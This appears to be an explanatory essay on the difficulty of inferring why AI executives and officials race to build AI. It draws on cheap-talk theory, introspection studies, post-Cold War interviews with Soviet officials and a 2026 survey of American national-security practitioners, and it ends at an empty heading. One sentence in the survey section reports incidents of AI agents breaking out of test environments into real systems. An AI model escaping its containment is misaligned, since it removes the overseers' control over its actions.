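# What interviews and surveys of policymakers and AI executives reveal about why they race

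## Why it is hard to learn motives by asking

Governments and companies are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the people in charge describe the competition as a race. Researchers, journalists and lawyers have asked officials, national-security staff and the heads of AI companies why they take part. The answers matter for policy because a measure that removes one reason for racing may leave another in place. Political scientists call such respondents elites, meaning people whose position gives them unusual influence over the decision under study. Their answers are hard to interpret because elites tend to be practised at answering questions and often have a stake in what the listener does next.

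### Four motives for one decision

Suppose a company learns that its main rival has trained a larger AI model than anyone before. Within a month, the company's chief executive approves an even larger training run, which will use enormous amounts of computing to fit a model to data.

An executive could approve the same budget for any of four motives, and so could an official approving a subsidy for domestic chip factories. The executive might have a security motive, competing so that a rival who gets ahead cannot harm or coerce the company or its country. The motive might be material, because customers buy the better model and the company needs the money. It might be status, the wish to rank first, which differs from the material motive because two companies can both grow rich but one can rise in rank only if another falls. Or it might be ideological, resting on a belief about who ought to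 control the technology or what it is for, such as the conviction that people with the right values should reach the most powerful systems before anyone else.

An executive's stated motive is the reason they give in an interview or on a stage, while the operative motive is the reason that changed the decision. The counterfactual test for an operative motive is whether the decision would have been different without that reason, if everything else had stayed the same. For example, an executive might say that the company trained a larger model because a rival was a security threat. If the company would have trained a model of the same size on the same date even if the executive had been certain that the rival could never threaten anyone, then security was not the operative motive, however sincerely the executive spoke of it.

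The test is awkward to apply when a decision has more than one motive. Fear and profit may both be operative because neither would have been enough alone. Or each may have been enough alone, in which case removing just one changes nothing, and only removing both shows that they mattered. These distinctions matter for policy because a verified agreement that neither company will train models beyond a certain size would satisfy a leader who races out of fear but frustrate one who races to be first.

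Researchers can't rerun a past decision with one reason removed to see whether the outcome changes, so they ask people why they acted. The answers can be misleading because people may misrepresent their motives for strategic reasons, say what sounds socially acceptable, or not fully understand their own motives. The people who agree to answer may also differ from those who don't.

### Answers that serve a purpose

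Strategic misrepresentation is a false or selective answer given to influence what others do. The standard analysis comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, when both would do better to agree on the same outcome without fighting. Part of his answer is that leaders know more than their opponents about their own strength and resolve, and have reasons to misstate them.

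In the model behind this, two states dispute the division of something, represented by a line from 0 to 1. State A picks a point x, with higher values better for A, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. A would win the war with probability p, and fighting would cost B an amount c. B will therefore accept any point up to p + c, beyond which war is the better gamble. In an invented example, p is 0.5 and c is either 0.1 or 0.3, but only B knows which. A would like to demand 0.6 if c is 0.1 and 0.8 if c is 0.3. But A learns nothing by asking B, because if A acted on the answer, B would claim the lower cost in either case to get the smaller demand. Fearon proves more generally that, unless A picks among demands at random, a costless announcement by B changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

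Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk because speakers can make them without penalty or commitment. Honest speakers also struggle to be believed. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight. Three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted in a cable that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Fearon argues that a statement carries information only if it comes with a burden or risk that would deter a speaker who did not mean it, such as mobilising troops or facing punishment from voters for breaking a public pledge.

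The same applies to the chief executive who tells an interviewer that the company had to train the larger model because a foreign competitor would otherwise get there first. Legislators weighing AI rules may hear the interview, and so may investors and the competitor. An executive who fears the competitor gains by saying this, but so does one who wants the revenue and would like the rules to stay light. Speakers also have reasons to hide their motives. Fearon notes that states may conceal how willing they are to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor, and an official who wants national dominance in AI has a similar reason to talk about defence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to states racing for superintelligence, treats this kind of private information as one source of danger but puts more weight on the difficulty of making binding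 promises.

The analogy is limited because Fearon's result concerns a message to an opponent in a single dispute, and a researcher is not an opponent. Fearon also allows that costless statements can be informative in some other bargaining situations, or where the parties deal with each other often enough to build reputations. His argument applies to an interview only to the extent that the answer will reach people whose conduct the speaker wants to change. It usually applies quite strongly to the head of a large AI company.

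### Who agrees to talk

Even when everyone answers honestly, selection bias can distort the results, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. In another invented example, half of 100 AI leaders are driven by security and half by status, and 40% of the first group agree to an interview but only 10% of the second. The researcher then speaks to 20 security-driven leaders and 5 status-driven ones. All 25 tell the truth, and the study reports that 80% of leaders race for security. Writing to ten times as many leaders would produce the same 80%, with a smaller margin of error.

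In *Interviewing policymaker elites*, Cairney, Williams and Head (2026) reviewed the advice that researchers give one another on reaching senior officials. They concluded that email and video calls have made interviews easier to arrange, but that the political obstacles have grown. Officials work under confidentiality rules and fear inquiries, and many will talk only to someone they know or whom a colleague vouches for. The likely result is what Cairney and colleagues call a streetlight effect, in which researchers speak to whoever is easiest to find or feels least at risk. In AI, that might mean policy staff, former employees and people who already give talks about the dangers of the technology, but it would seldom include the people who approve the budgets.

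The practical remedies have their own problems. Evans's *Elite Interviewing*, a guide for students of American politics, sensibly recommends approaching staff when members of Congress have no time, but an aide may know what the member said about a decision and not what motivated it. Asking each interviewee to suggest the next one keeps the study inside a single circle of acquaintances. Any group a researcher assembles from whoever is reachable, without known chances of selection, is a convenience sample. Who is missing from such a sample matters as much for surveys as for interviews, including the 2026 survey of 111 American national-security practitioners.

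### The wish for approval

People who misrepresent their motives strategically are trying to change what somebody does. Social desirability bias is the more ordinary tendency to shade answers towards what the listener or one's peers approve of, even when nothing is at stake. An engineer at an AI company whose colleagues admire caution may say that the company builds powerful models to make them safe, and leave out the pleasure of beating a rival lab. The same engineer might freely mention that pleasure to a friend who works there.

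The direction of the bias depends on the audience. Defence officials will probably approve of resolve towards China, safety researchers of reluctance to race, and shareholders of growth. Because the bias does not push all leaders towards the same motive, an analyst cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Wanting to be first for its own sake may be the hardest of the four motives to admit, since few audiences reward it. But this is a guess about industry norms, and it could be wrong for founders who like to boast.

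Evans recalls a colleague who interviewed lawmakers and staff about the treatment of women in their chamber. Some of them were uncomfortable with the questions, and Evans expects such discomfort to make answers less accurate. Cairney and colleagues describe a trade-off between challenging an official, as social scientists often learn to do, and deferring to one, which may get a wary official to say more. But deference leaves officials' flattering accounts of their own motives unexamined.

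### What people know about their own reasons

Even people who answer candidly may not know their own motives. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence for this, though psychologists still argue about the article. In its best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

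In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs, such as "ocean-moon", were meant to prompt a particular answer to a later question, such as "Tide" when the students were asked to name a detergent. These pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, yet almost none mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

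Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by reporting what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering what did. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had participants read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants then judged the applicant and said how much each detail had swayed them. Their reports matched the true effects almost perfectly for her intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94, but for how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. A second group, who never saw the file and only heard the details in summary, gave nearly the same reports. So when participants explained their judgments accurately, it seems to have been because common sense gave the correct explanation.

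The same could happen with the chief executive. Suppose three days of admiring newspaper coverage of the rival's model tipped the decision. Asked about it a year later, the executive describes an analysis of customer demand. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook small causes of large effects, and a few headlines seem too minor a reason to spend a fortune on computing. People in the industry also commonly say that companies build larger models because their rivals will. An executive who gives this explanation may be remembering the decision, or may only be repeating the usual account of such decisions.

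Nisbett and Wilson admitted to weaknesses in their evidence. Shoppers in the stocking study might have denied that position affected their choice partly to avoid looking silly. In several studies the hidden influence was only one of the causes, so people who named a different cause could have been correct. Critics soon objected that the article never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found signs of self-knowledge.

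The strongest newer evidence against the sceptics is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes, or two films, that differed on nine features, and then stated how much weight they had given each feature. A statistical model recovered the actual weights from the choices. For homes, the average correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another; for films it was 0.57. Decision scientists polled by the team had predicted 0.44 for homes. The researchers also paid observers to work out each participant's weights from the choices. Participants did clearly better than the observers, which should not happen if they were only applying common sense or watching their own behaviour.

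It is uncertain how much of this applies to a head of government or a company. Morris and colleagues put the relevant features on the screen, told people beforehand to notice how they were choosing, and asked them straight afterwards. A leader who weighs a memo with five listed considerations is in a similar situation, and can probably say which of them mattered. The shoppers were not, because nobody thinks of a stocking's position on a table as one of its features. A concern for the study of AI racing is that rank might influence leaders more the way table position influenced the shoppers, without appearing in the memo.

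*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics about introspection, argues that they confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection properly applies only to the process. This may defend introspection, but it helps less with studying motives, because the motive a leader acts on is by definition a cause of the decision. A leader could accurately describe every step of a deliberation without knowing which consideration determined the outcome.

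### What anonymity changes

Interviewers usually respond to these problems by offering interviewees some protection. Evans describes the usual terms in Washington. An interview may be on the record, which allows everything to be attributed by name; not for attribution, which allows quotation without the name; on background, which allows neither quotation nor naming; or off the record, which is for context only. Many officials also refuse to be recorded so that they can later deny a quotation.

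Anonymity reduces social desirability bias most when respondents fear the judgment of colleagues and the public. It helps less in a face-to-face conversation, because the interviewer still hears the answer. It also removes the personal motive for strategic misrepresentation, which is the fear of losing a job or a contract over a frank remark. But respondents can still gain from influencing the overall results. An official who wants a larger budget for AI knows that a headline reading "most officials fear falling behind China" will help even if it names no one, and can slant an anonymous answer accordingly.

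A promise of anonymity may persuade some reluctant people to take part, but it doesn't eliminate selection bias, because those with the most to hide can still decline. Nor does it help people understand their own motives, as the shoppers, who were already anonymous, show. Heads of AI companies are also hard to keep anonymous because there are so few of them. A quotation from "the chief executive of a leading laboratory" could have come from perhaps half a dozen people, and anyone who knows the industry can guess which one. Survey designers have tried to get around some of these problems with list experiments and conjoint experiments, which spare respondents from admitting to any particular motive.

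### How far an answer should move a belief

Answers can still be evidence about motives. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an answer is if one motive is at work than if another is. Multiplying the earlier odds of one motive against the other by this ratio gives the updated odds.

The figures in this example are invented. An analyst thinks a certain leader is equally likely to be driven by security or by status, so the odds are 1 to 1. The leader says the company races because of a foreign rival. Suppose 90% of security-driven leaders would say this, and 80% of status-driven leaders would too, because it is the respectable answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, so the odds on security become 1.125 to 1, a probability of about 53%. The leader gave a clear and relevant answer to a direct question, but it raised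 the analyst's estimate by only about three percentage points.

Now suppose the leader admits that a verified halt by both sides would have been a disappointment. Perhaps 60% of status-driven leaders would admit this, but only 20% of security-driven ones, who ought to have been relieved. Status-driven leaders are then three times as likely to admit it, so the admission raises the probability that the leader is status-driven from 50% to 75%. This second answer is stronger evidence than the first, although fewer leaders of either kind would give it. How often a statement comes up in interviews is therefore a poor guide to its strength as evidence.

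In the limiting case, cheap talk, every leader has reason to cite the foreign rival, so the two percentages are equal, the ratio is 1 and the belief doesn't change. Repetition also adds little. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.125 would together raise the probability from 50% to about 76%, but the same line from one leader in ten interviews counts as only one piece of evidence.

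The percentages are the method's weak point, because nobody has measured them for AI leaders. Analysts have to estimate them and may disagree, but writing the estimates down at least shows where they disagree.

### What interviews can establish

Jeffrey Berry, a political scientist who has spent much of his career interviewing lobbyists, warned in *Validity and Reliability Issues in Elite Interviewing* (2002) that people who grant interviews have purposes of their own and no obligation to be objective. He advised researchers to interview them anyway, but to check each account against other sources and ask interviewees to criticise their own case.

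Interviews are more reliable for facts that a participant saw or knew at the time. Nisbett and Wilson, despite their scepticism, granted that people have a great deal of private knowledge about their own history, what they were attending to and what they planned. An interviewer can ask the executive questions that few outsiders could answer, such as when the executive first heard of the rival's model, which alternatives were considered, who argued for waiting, and how far ahead the executive believed the rival was. Evans similarly advises asking why a particular member of Congress joined a particular committee and leaving the generalising to the researcher, because concrete questions leave less room for partisan distortion.

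Such facts can also settle questions about motive indirectly. If the executive approved the larger run in March and first heard of the rival's model in May, the rival's model was not the reason, even if the press release said it was. It is also informative if nobody proposed a smaller run or approaching the rival. Beliefs about rivals matter most for the security motive, since a leader who thought the rival was two years behind had little to fear in the short term. Interviewees can misstate these facts and beliefs, but researchers can check their answers against calendars, emails and the accounts of other people at the meeting, which they can't do with a claim about someone's private motives.

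It is hard to find a good time to ask leaders about their motives. Widner (2022), in *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies*, lists fading and selective memory among the standard doubts about interview evidence, and Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes after an event. But leaders have the most to gain from a convenient answer in the months just after a decision, when their memory is fresh. Cairney and colleagues observe that officials' more valuable reflections often become public only long afterwards, once they have left their posts.

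## Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War

Some of the people who ran the Soviet side of the nuclear arms race explained their reasons after leaving their posts. Between 1990 and 1994 John Hines asked generals, missile designers and Communist Party officials why the Soviet Union had built so many nuclear weapons. Hines was a former American army officer who had spent much of the 1980s analysing Soviet strategy in Washington. He worked for a contractor called BDM, and his sponsor was the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American military power with that of rivals. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compares the answers with American estimates made during the race. Hines's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), uses the same interviews and explains more fully how he obtained them.

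### The witnesses

The study contains records of 40 conversations with 22 Soviet witnesses and one conversation each with seven Americans, including the former defence secretaries Harold Brown and James Schlesinger. Eleven of the Soviet witnesses were generals or higher. The most senior was Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who headed the General Staff, the military's central planning body, from 1984 to 1988. General Andrian Danilevich served on the General Staff for 26 years and directed the writing of its main secret work on strategy. Viktor Surikov was deputy director of the leading missile research institute. Danilevich and Vitalii Tsygichko, who built mathematical models of nuclear war, together supplied 13 of the 40 records. None of those interviewed belonged to the group of five leaders who, by the witnesses' account, settled most defence questions under Leonid Brezhnev.

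Surikov and Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser in the Party's defence-industry department, helped Hines reach the others. They arranged several of the important interviews and explained who had decided what, which Hines used to judge how much weight to give each witness. Early on, many officials were afraid to be alone with a foreigner and came in groups, so Hines talked politely to the group and then made separate appointments. Some witnesses needed several meetings over three or four years before they would say anything useful.

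He asked everyone the same questions where he could, and tried to keep witnesses from hearing one another's answers. This did not always work. For example, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, gave his interview in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in.

Hines and colleagues preferred to work from tapes, but many witnesses disliked recorders, especially in the first year or so, when several were not yet convinced that the Cold War had ended. The records of some interviews, including those with Akhromeev and Surikov, are based on notes, and others are summaries the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterwards. When a question made a witness uncomfortable, the interviewer rephrased it or made a provocative remark, which may have produced fuller answers but also made them harder to compare.

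### What they said drove the build-up

Almost all the witnesses said they had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike, an attack meant to destroy Soviet missiles on the ground. "We were very afraid of the Americans," Korobushin said in 1992. He asked why else his side would have needed missiles that could launch within 60 seconds. Older commanders remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941 and were determined never again to wait for an enemy to strike first.

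Tsygichko described one reason the Soviet General Staff feared an American first strike. In the mid-1960s it set off buried explosives near full-scale missile silos. In some types of ground, a blast a kilometre away could push a silo three metres upwards. Planners concluded that nuclear explosions at ground level would easily disable silos, and assumed that American scientists knew this too. Satellite photographs then showed American silos standing close together with little overhead cover. The General Staff reasoned that these silos could not survive an attack, so the Americans must intend to fire first. But American planners counted a silo as destroyed only if satellites could see lasting damage, which led them to prefer explosions in the air. They do not seem to have shared the Soviet view of how fragile silos were, so the Soviet fear was probably sincere but based on a mistake.

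It had some basis, though. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that American war plans consistently included an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack.

Soviet officials could also use fear to justify building weapons. Around 1971 Sergei Blagovolin, then just out of university, worked on an estimate that American industry could produce 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within months of mobilising. He said officials used the figures to justify Soviet weapons programmes through the 1970s and 1980s.

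Hines concluded that the defence industry was the main force behind the number of weapons. Its most powerful figure was Dmitri Ustinov, who oversaw it for the Party and became defence minister in 1976. Kataev recalled a factory director asking Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?", and Ustinov took them. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had overseen nuclear testing, repeatedly proposed cutting the many types of missile to two or three, but Ustinov refused because of the jobs at stake. The leadership met near Yalta in 1969 to choose between two new intercontinental missiles and ended up building both.

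This is closest to a material motive, although the managers wanted steady production and employment rather than profit. Hines also applied a version of the counterfactual test, judging that the Soviet Union would probably have gone on expanding its arsenal even if the United States had slowed its own programmes. But witnesses said that most new technology, such as missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, was copied from American advances or developed in response to them. Rivalry with the United States therefore seems to explain much of what kinds of weapon the Soviet Union developed, while industry seems to explain much of how many it made.

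Several witnesses admitted that their leaders had wanted more than parity, or rough equality, with the United States. Tsygichko said the drive for superiority began in the early 1970s and that Moscow officially adopted the idea of parity only after 1985. Danilevich said both the Soviet Union and the United States had sought superiority. Hines interpreted this mainly as a security motive, because the witnesses described a nuclear balance so unstable that whoever stopped trying to lead would soon fall dangerously behind. But leaders who wanted superiority for status would have built the same missiles and could have given the same explanation. Burr and Savranskaya, citing later oral histories, write of a Soviet "strategic inferiority complex", which sounds more like a status motive. The interviews do not show which motive mattered more.

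Doctrine, the official view of how to fight a war, had an uneven influence. Marshal Andrei Grechko, defence minister from 1967 to 1976, wanted to hit American missiles before they were launched, so he preferred building more missiles to protecting the existing ones. Under Ustinov, Danilevich said, planners often had to fit strategy around whatever weapons the factories delivered. The leadership sometimes ignored military analysis. In the early 1970s, Tsygichko and his colleagues modelled a nuclear war in Europe and found that using just 2% of the available weapons would halt all operations for two days. The General Staff accepted that such weapons had little military use, but the Party's Central Committee rejected the findings and ordered modernisation of the weapons to continue.

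### Where the witnesses contradict each other

Soviet officials, some of whom had worked in the same office, gave incompatible accounts of important facts. They disagreed, for example, about pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to strike. Akhromeev said in 1991 that the Soviet Union had never intended to use nuclear weapons first, and that pre-emption had not been technically possible until very recently. Danilevich said it had been Soviet doctrine throughout the 1960s, and that the leadership had renounced it by 1980. Korobushin said the forces prepared to launch only after detecting incoming missiles. Hines and colleagues record Surikov saying in September 1993 that pre-emption was the basic Soviet posture, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their missiles and communications would survive an American attack.

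Hines tried to reconcile these accounts by concluding that the political leadership had given up pre-emption while the military kept it as an option. That would mean several witnesses were right about the part of the system they knew, but this conclusion is hard to reconcile with Akhromeev's claim that pre-emption had been impossible.

The officials also disagreed about whether an automatic launch system existed. Korobushin said that one called Dead Hand could launch the remaining missiles if the entire leadership died. Surikov, who said he had helped design it, told Hines that Akhromeev had rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's own advice. Danilevich also said that the Soviets had stopped developing such triggers because they were too dangerous. Hines could not establish whether the system had ever gone into service. Since senior insiders disagreed about this, their recollections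 of why they built what they did deserve at least as much caution.

The officials also disagreed about whether Moscow feared an American nuclear attack in the early 1980s. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected, had reported that it did. Akhromeev called his account a self-serving falsification and said that nobody had considered war imminent. But Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, could not recall a tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Kataev said his department had organised night shifts in what it considered a "pre-wartime period". Akhromeev was still advising President Gorbachev when he gave his answer, whereas Kataev and Batenin spoke in December 1992 and August 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Akhromeev may have been protecting the state's reputation, or the three men may have remembered the period differently because they worked in different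 offices.

Witnesses sometimes agreed about a decision but disagreed about the reason for it. The Soviet Union cancelled a mobile intercontinental missile in 1968. Igor Illarionov, a long-serving aide to Ustinov, blamed Grechko, saying he had no interest in making missiles survivable. Nikolai Kravets, a general in the missile forces, said the cancellation followed a test that ended in a massive explosion. Both reasons may have contributed, but Ustinov had often been at odds with Grechko, and Illarionov's account made Grechko look worse.

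### American estimates in the light of the testimony

The interviews suggest that American observers erred in both directions. In 1976 Team B, a group of outside experts whom the director of the CIA had invited to challenge the official estimates, concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Several witnesses gave a different account. Iurii Mozzhorin, who had directed Surikov's institute, said that its modelling had shown in 1968 that the country could not win even by striking first. Danilevich remembered a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When an officer asked him to press a button for a practice launch, Brezhnev's hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether it was definitely an exercise.

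Brown and some other Americans, by contrast, had thought that Moscow accepted parity, but the witnesses contradicted them too. Hines found that virtually every American observer had underestimated the defence industry, and that many had therefore assumed surplus weapons served a strategic purpose. For example, American intelligence analysts noticed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than silos, and assumed the extra missiles were for reloading the silos during a long nuclear war. In 1991 Efim Liuboshits, an analyst at the missile forces' main institute, wrote in the Soviet army's newspaper that factories had delivered missiles the defence ministry never ordered, until the number in storage was ten times what alert duty required.

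The testimony supported other American judgements. Most officials had believed that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war but would fight if deterrence failed, and that they would try to keep a war in Europe conventional. The testimony also supported those who had suspected that the Soviets sought superiority, although many of them had assumed that the purpose was to fight and win a war.

A senior strategist who had contributed to the American estimates for years acknowledged to Hines that he and his colleagues were frustrated with American leaders who refused to think about fighting a nuclear war. They had used the image of a Soviet Union ready for such a war to embarrass and pressure those leaders.

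### Memory, blame and the choice of witnesses

By the early 1990s most of these officials had no budget to defend and no adversary to deter, so they had much less reason to misrepresent events strategically. But they still had reputations to protect, and they were describing events up to 30 years old. Kataev, for example, listed the American MX missile among the threats of the mid-1960s. When Hines objected that the MX programme had not started until the 1970s, Kataev insisted that Soviet intelligence had reported the name possibly as early as 1963. He may have been right about the name, but hindsight can also lead people to remember a later threat as coming before the Soviet programme it is supposed to explain. Burr and Savranskaya open their summary with the account of Brezhnev's trembling hand, which comes from Danilevich alone, speaking twenty years after the exercise.

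Self-justification is hard to detect in these interviews. The generals blamed the industrialists, and many witnesses blamed Brezhnev, Grechko or Ustinov, who were all dead by then. General Makhmut Gareev said that when Ustinov became minister the military felt it had been "taken over by the enemy". A general would probably say this whether or not industry was in charge, so it is weak evidence that industry was. Kataev's stories about waste are stronger evidence because he had worked on the industrial side. But he may have had a grievance, since he had raised the waste with his superiors at the time and they had told him not to concern himself with it.

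Hines could not interview some of the most valuable witnesses. Three officials who had agreed to talk died first, including Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who ran the General Staff until 1984 and was Ustinov's main opponent. Akhromeev killed himself six months after his second interview. The remaining witnesses were people willing to talk to an American, and Kataev and Surikov had introduced several of them. If the two men mostly suggested colleagues who shared their view of the system, the witnesses' agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

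Hines had a personal stake in the question, which he described openly. In the early 1980s he had argued inside the Pentagon that Soviet planners wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons, and intelligence managers had cut his briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to twelve minutes without substance. A decade later he checked witnesses' statements partly against his own knowledge of the subject, which made it easier for them to confirm what he already believed. His conclusion about the defence industry is less open to this suspicion, since he said nobody in Washington could reasonably have known it at the time.

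Documents could have settled some of these doubts, but Soviet archives for the years after 1963 were almost entirely closed. Hines had lectures from the General Staff's academy, which an Afghan colonel had copied in the 1970s, and issues of a formerly secret military journal. Both largely support what the witnesses said about doctrine. They help much less in explaining why factories made so many missiles, so the study's most surprising claim is among the hardest to check. Burr and Savranskaya report that Andrew Marshall, who headed the Office of Net Assessment, was not entirely persuaded by it. They also report that later oral-history meetings supported the picture of a Soviet leadership afraid of nuclear war. But Tsygichko took part in one of those meetings too, so they were not fully independent of the study.

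### How far the answers moved

The case gives a rough idea of how much testimony can change once the stakes are gone. During the Cold War, Soviet leaders publicly denied seeking superiority, but their officials later admitted they had pursued it. The leaders also threatened to answer any nuclear attack, however small, with their whole arsenal, but witnesses later said the leadership would have decided what to do when the time came.

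Kataev was slow to give up the official line on this point, and one interview, even after the Cold War, would have recorded only that line. In June 1993, two years after they first met, he was still telling Hines that a single warhead would have brought a full response. Hines asked him to imagine three American missiles hitting isolated military targets in Siberia and the Soviet Far East, and to think about how the five leaders he had worked with behaved under stress. Kataev stood up, struggled for some time and said, "I just don't know."

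Soviet officials' claim that they had feared an American attack changed least after the Cold War. Sceptics were right to discount it during the Cold War, when officials could benefit from making it whether or not it was true. Officials who repeated it in 1993 had less to gain, so it deserves more weight, although fear is also the most flattering explanation for an arms build-up. If AI leaders resemble these officials, their talk of dangerous rivals may be sincere and still explain only part of what they build. They may be leaving out more informative motives, namely the wish to be ahead and the needs of organisations that have to keep growing.

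The comparison has limits. Soviet leaders made the public statements, but most of the later interviews were with their subordinates, so some of the difference between the two came from who was speaking. The interviewees' state had also collapsed, which removed much of their reason for loyalty and secrecy. Officials on a winning side and executives whose companies survive may never become as frank. Soviet factories could also keep producing missiles nobody needed, whereas an AI company eventually has to satisfy customers or investors.

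## A 2026 survey of 111 American national-security practitioners

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 Americans who work on AI and national security. They answered more than 70 questions about AI's dangers, military uses and regulation. Unlike the Soviet officials Hines interviewed after their arms race ended, these respondents are still competing, and their answers can still affect budgets and treaties.

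The researchers hoped to learn respondents' "inner worldviews, and by extension, the actual basis for their decision-making". The answers are informative about what these people think of AI policy, but much less so about why the United States competes.

### Who answered

IST recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so this is a convenience sample. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people (32%) completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The survey took about 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 to everyone who finished. Most people filled in an online form, but 16 answered in an interview. IST kept the answers confidential and published only totals and unattributed quotations.

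Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the American government, for a median of ten years. Almost half of this group had served in the Defense Department, and a third in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. Some were former under secretaries or retired lieutenant generals. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Philip Reiner, who heads IST, describing the respondents at the launch event as people who "actually have to make decisions". Some of them surely do, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report how many still held office, and a retired official may have had no part in any recent decision about AI.

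The respondents also knew the subject unusually well. About 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. An official who approves large computing budgets but doesn't follow the AI debate would have been less likely to appear in it.

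The survey also closed just before a run of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. In a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said she was sure these incidents would have influenced the results.

### Speed, safety and the rivalry with China

When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% of respondents chose a balance of the two, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 2% strongly favoured speed, compared with 12% who strongly favoured safety.

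Respondents also said which kind of AI system should have priority. Only 10% chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are racing to build. Another 28% chose general-purpose systems with little autonomy, 28% chose autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, and 22% chose narrow systems with little autonomy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that respondents would avoid prioritising the most autonomous general systems. That fairly describes their priorities, but people who put something else first may still want the United States to build such systems.

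Most respondents (54%) expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to lower the risk. Another 27% were uncertain, and most of the rest said it would depend on factors such as how each country used AI and which was ahead.

Of the respondents, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% opposed this, and 17% were unsure. Most of the 14 people who chose "Other" gave conditional support, for example because they doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. The question was about weapons, so a respondent could favour arms control and still oppose any limit on training larger models. Respondents had less confidence in international coordination than in any other listed way of reducing catastrophic risk.

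### How much risk respondents would accept

About a quarter of respondents put the probability of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher. Respondents also gave their views on how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 26% would accept 5% or more and 24% were too uncertain to choose a figure.

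Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them placed the risk in a higher range than their own limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. That puts the risk at or above the limit for 34 of the 56, or 61%. Reiner and Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, wrote in the foreword that "a majority of respondents" held this view, but 34 people are only 31% of the 111. Appendix A includes a stronger claim in a chart heading, that most experts placed the risk above their limit. Only 45% of the 56 clearly did, because the nine who chose the same range for both could have thought the risk was slightly above or slightly below their limit.

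The limit was the risk that respondents would accept for American leadership, whereas the estimate covered a catastrophe caused by any AI, including one built in China or used by terrorists. Respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the top threat, with 72% placing it in their top three. A respondent who expected a catastrophe to start that way could put the risk above their limit and still want the United States to build AI faster, without considering the race itself too dangerous.

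### Whether to race or restrain

Respondents could also answer some questions in their own words. When asked what the national-security community most misunderstood about AI, some emphasised winning the competition. Others would have moved resources towards "arms control" measures, even if this somewhat reduced American capability. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and were holding back innovation. Another thought the contest between the most advanced American and Chinese models might matter less than whose models other countries' governments and armed forces came to depend on.

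Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also summarise answers about the opportunities that AI offers. Their main finding is that respondents saw more value in preventing a conflict than in winning one, although a "vocal minority" thought the advantage lay in American primacy. It is unclear how common the preference for prevention was, because they give no counts for either position, and they attribute the preference to "the majority" but then write that no single theme had a majority. They used language models to help identify themes, then read all the answers to check the results.

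Even a count of the respondents who wanted primacy would not have shown whether they wanted it for security or for status. The Soviet officials' talk of superiority was ambiguous in the same way.

### Why these attitudes do not reveal motives

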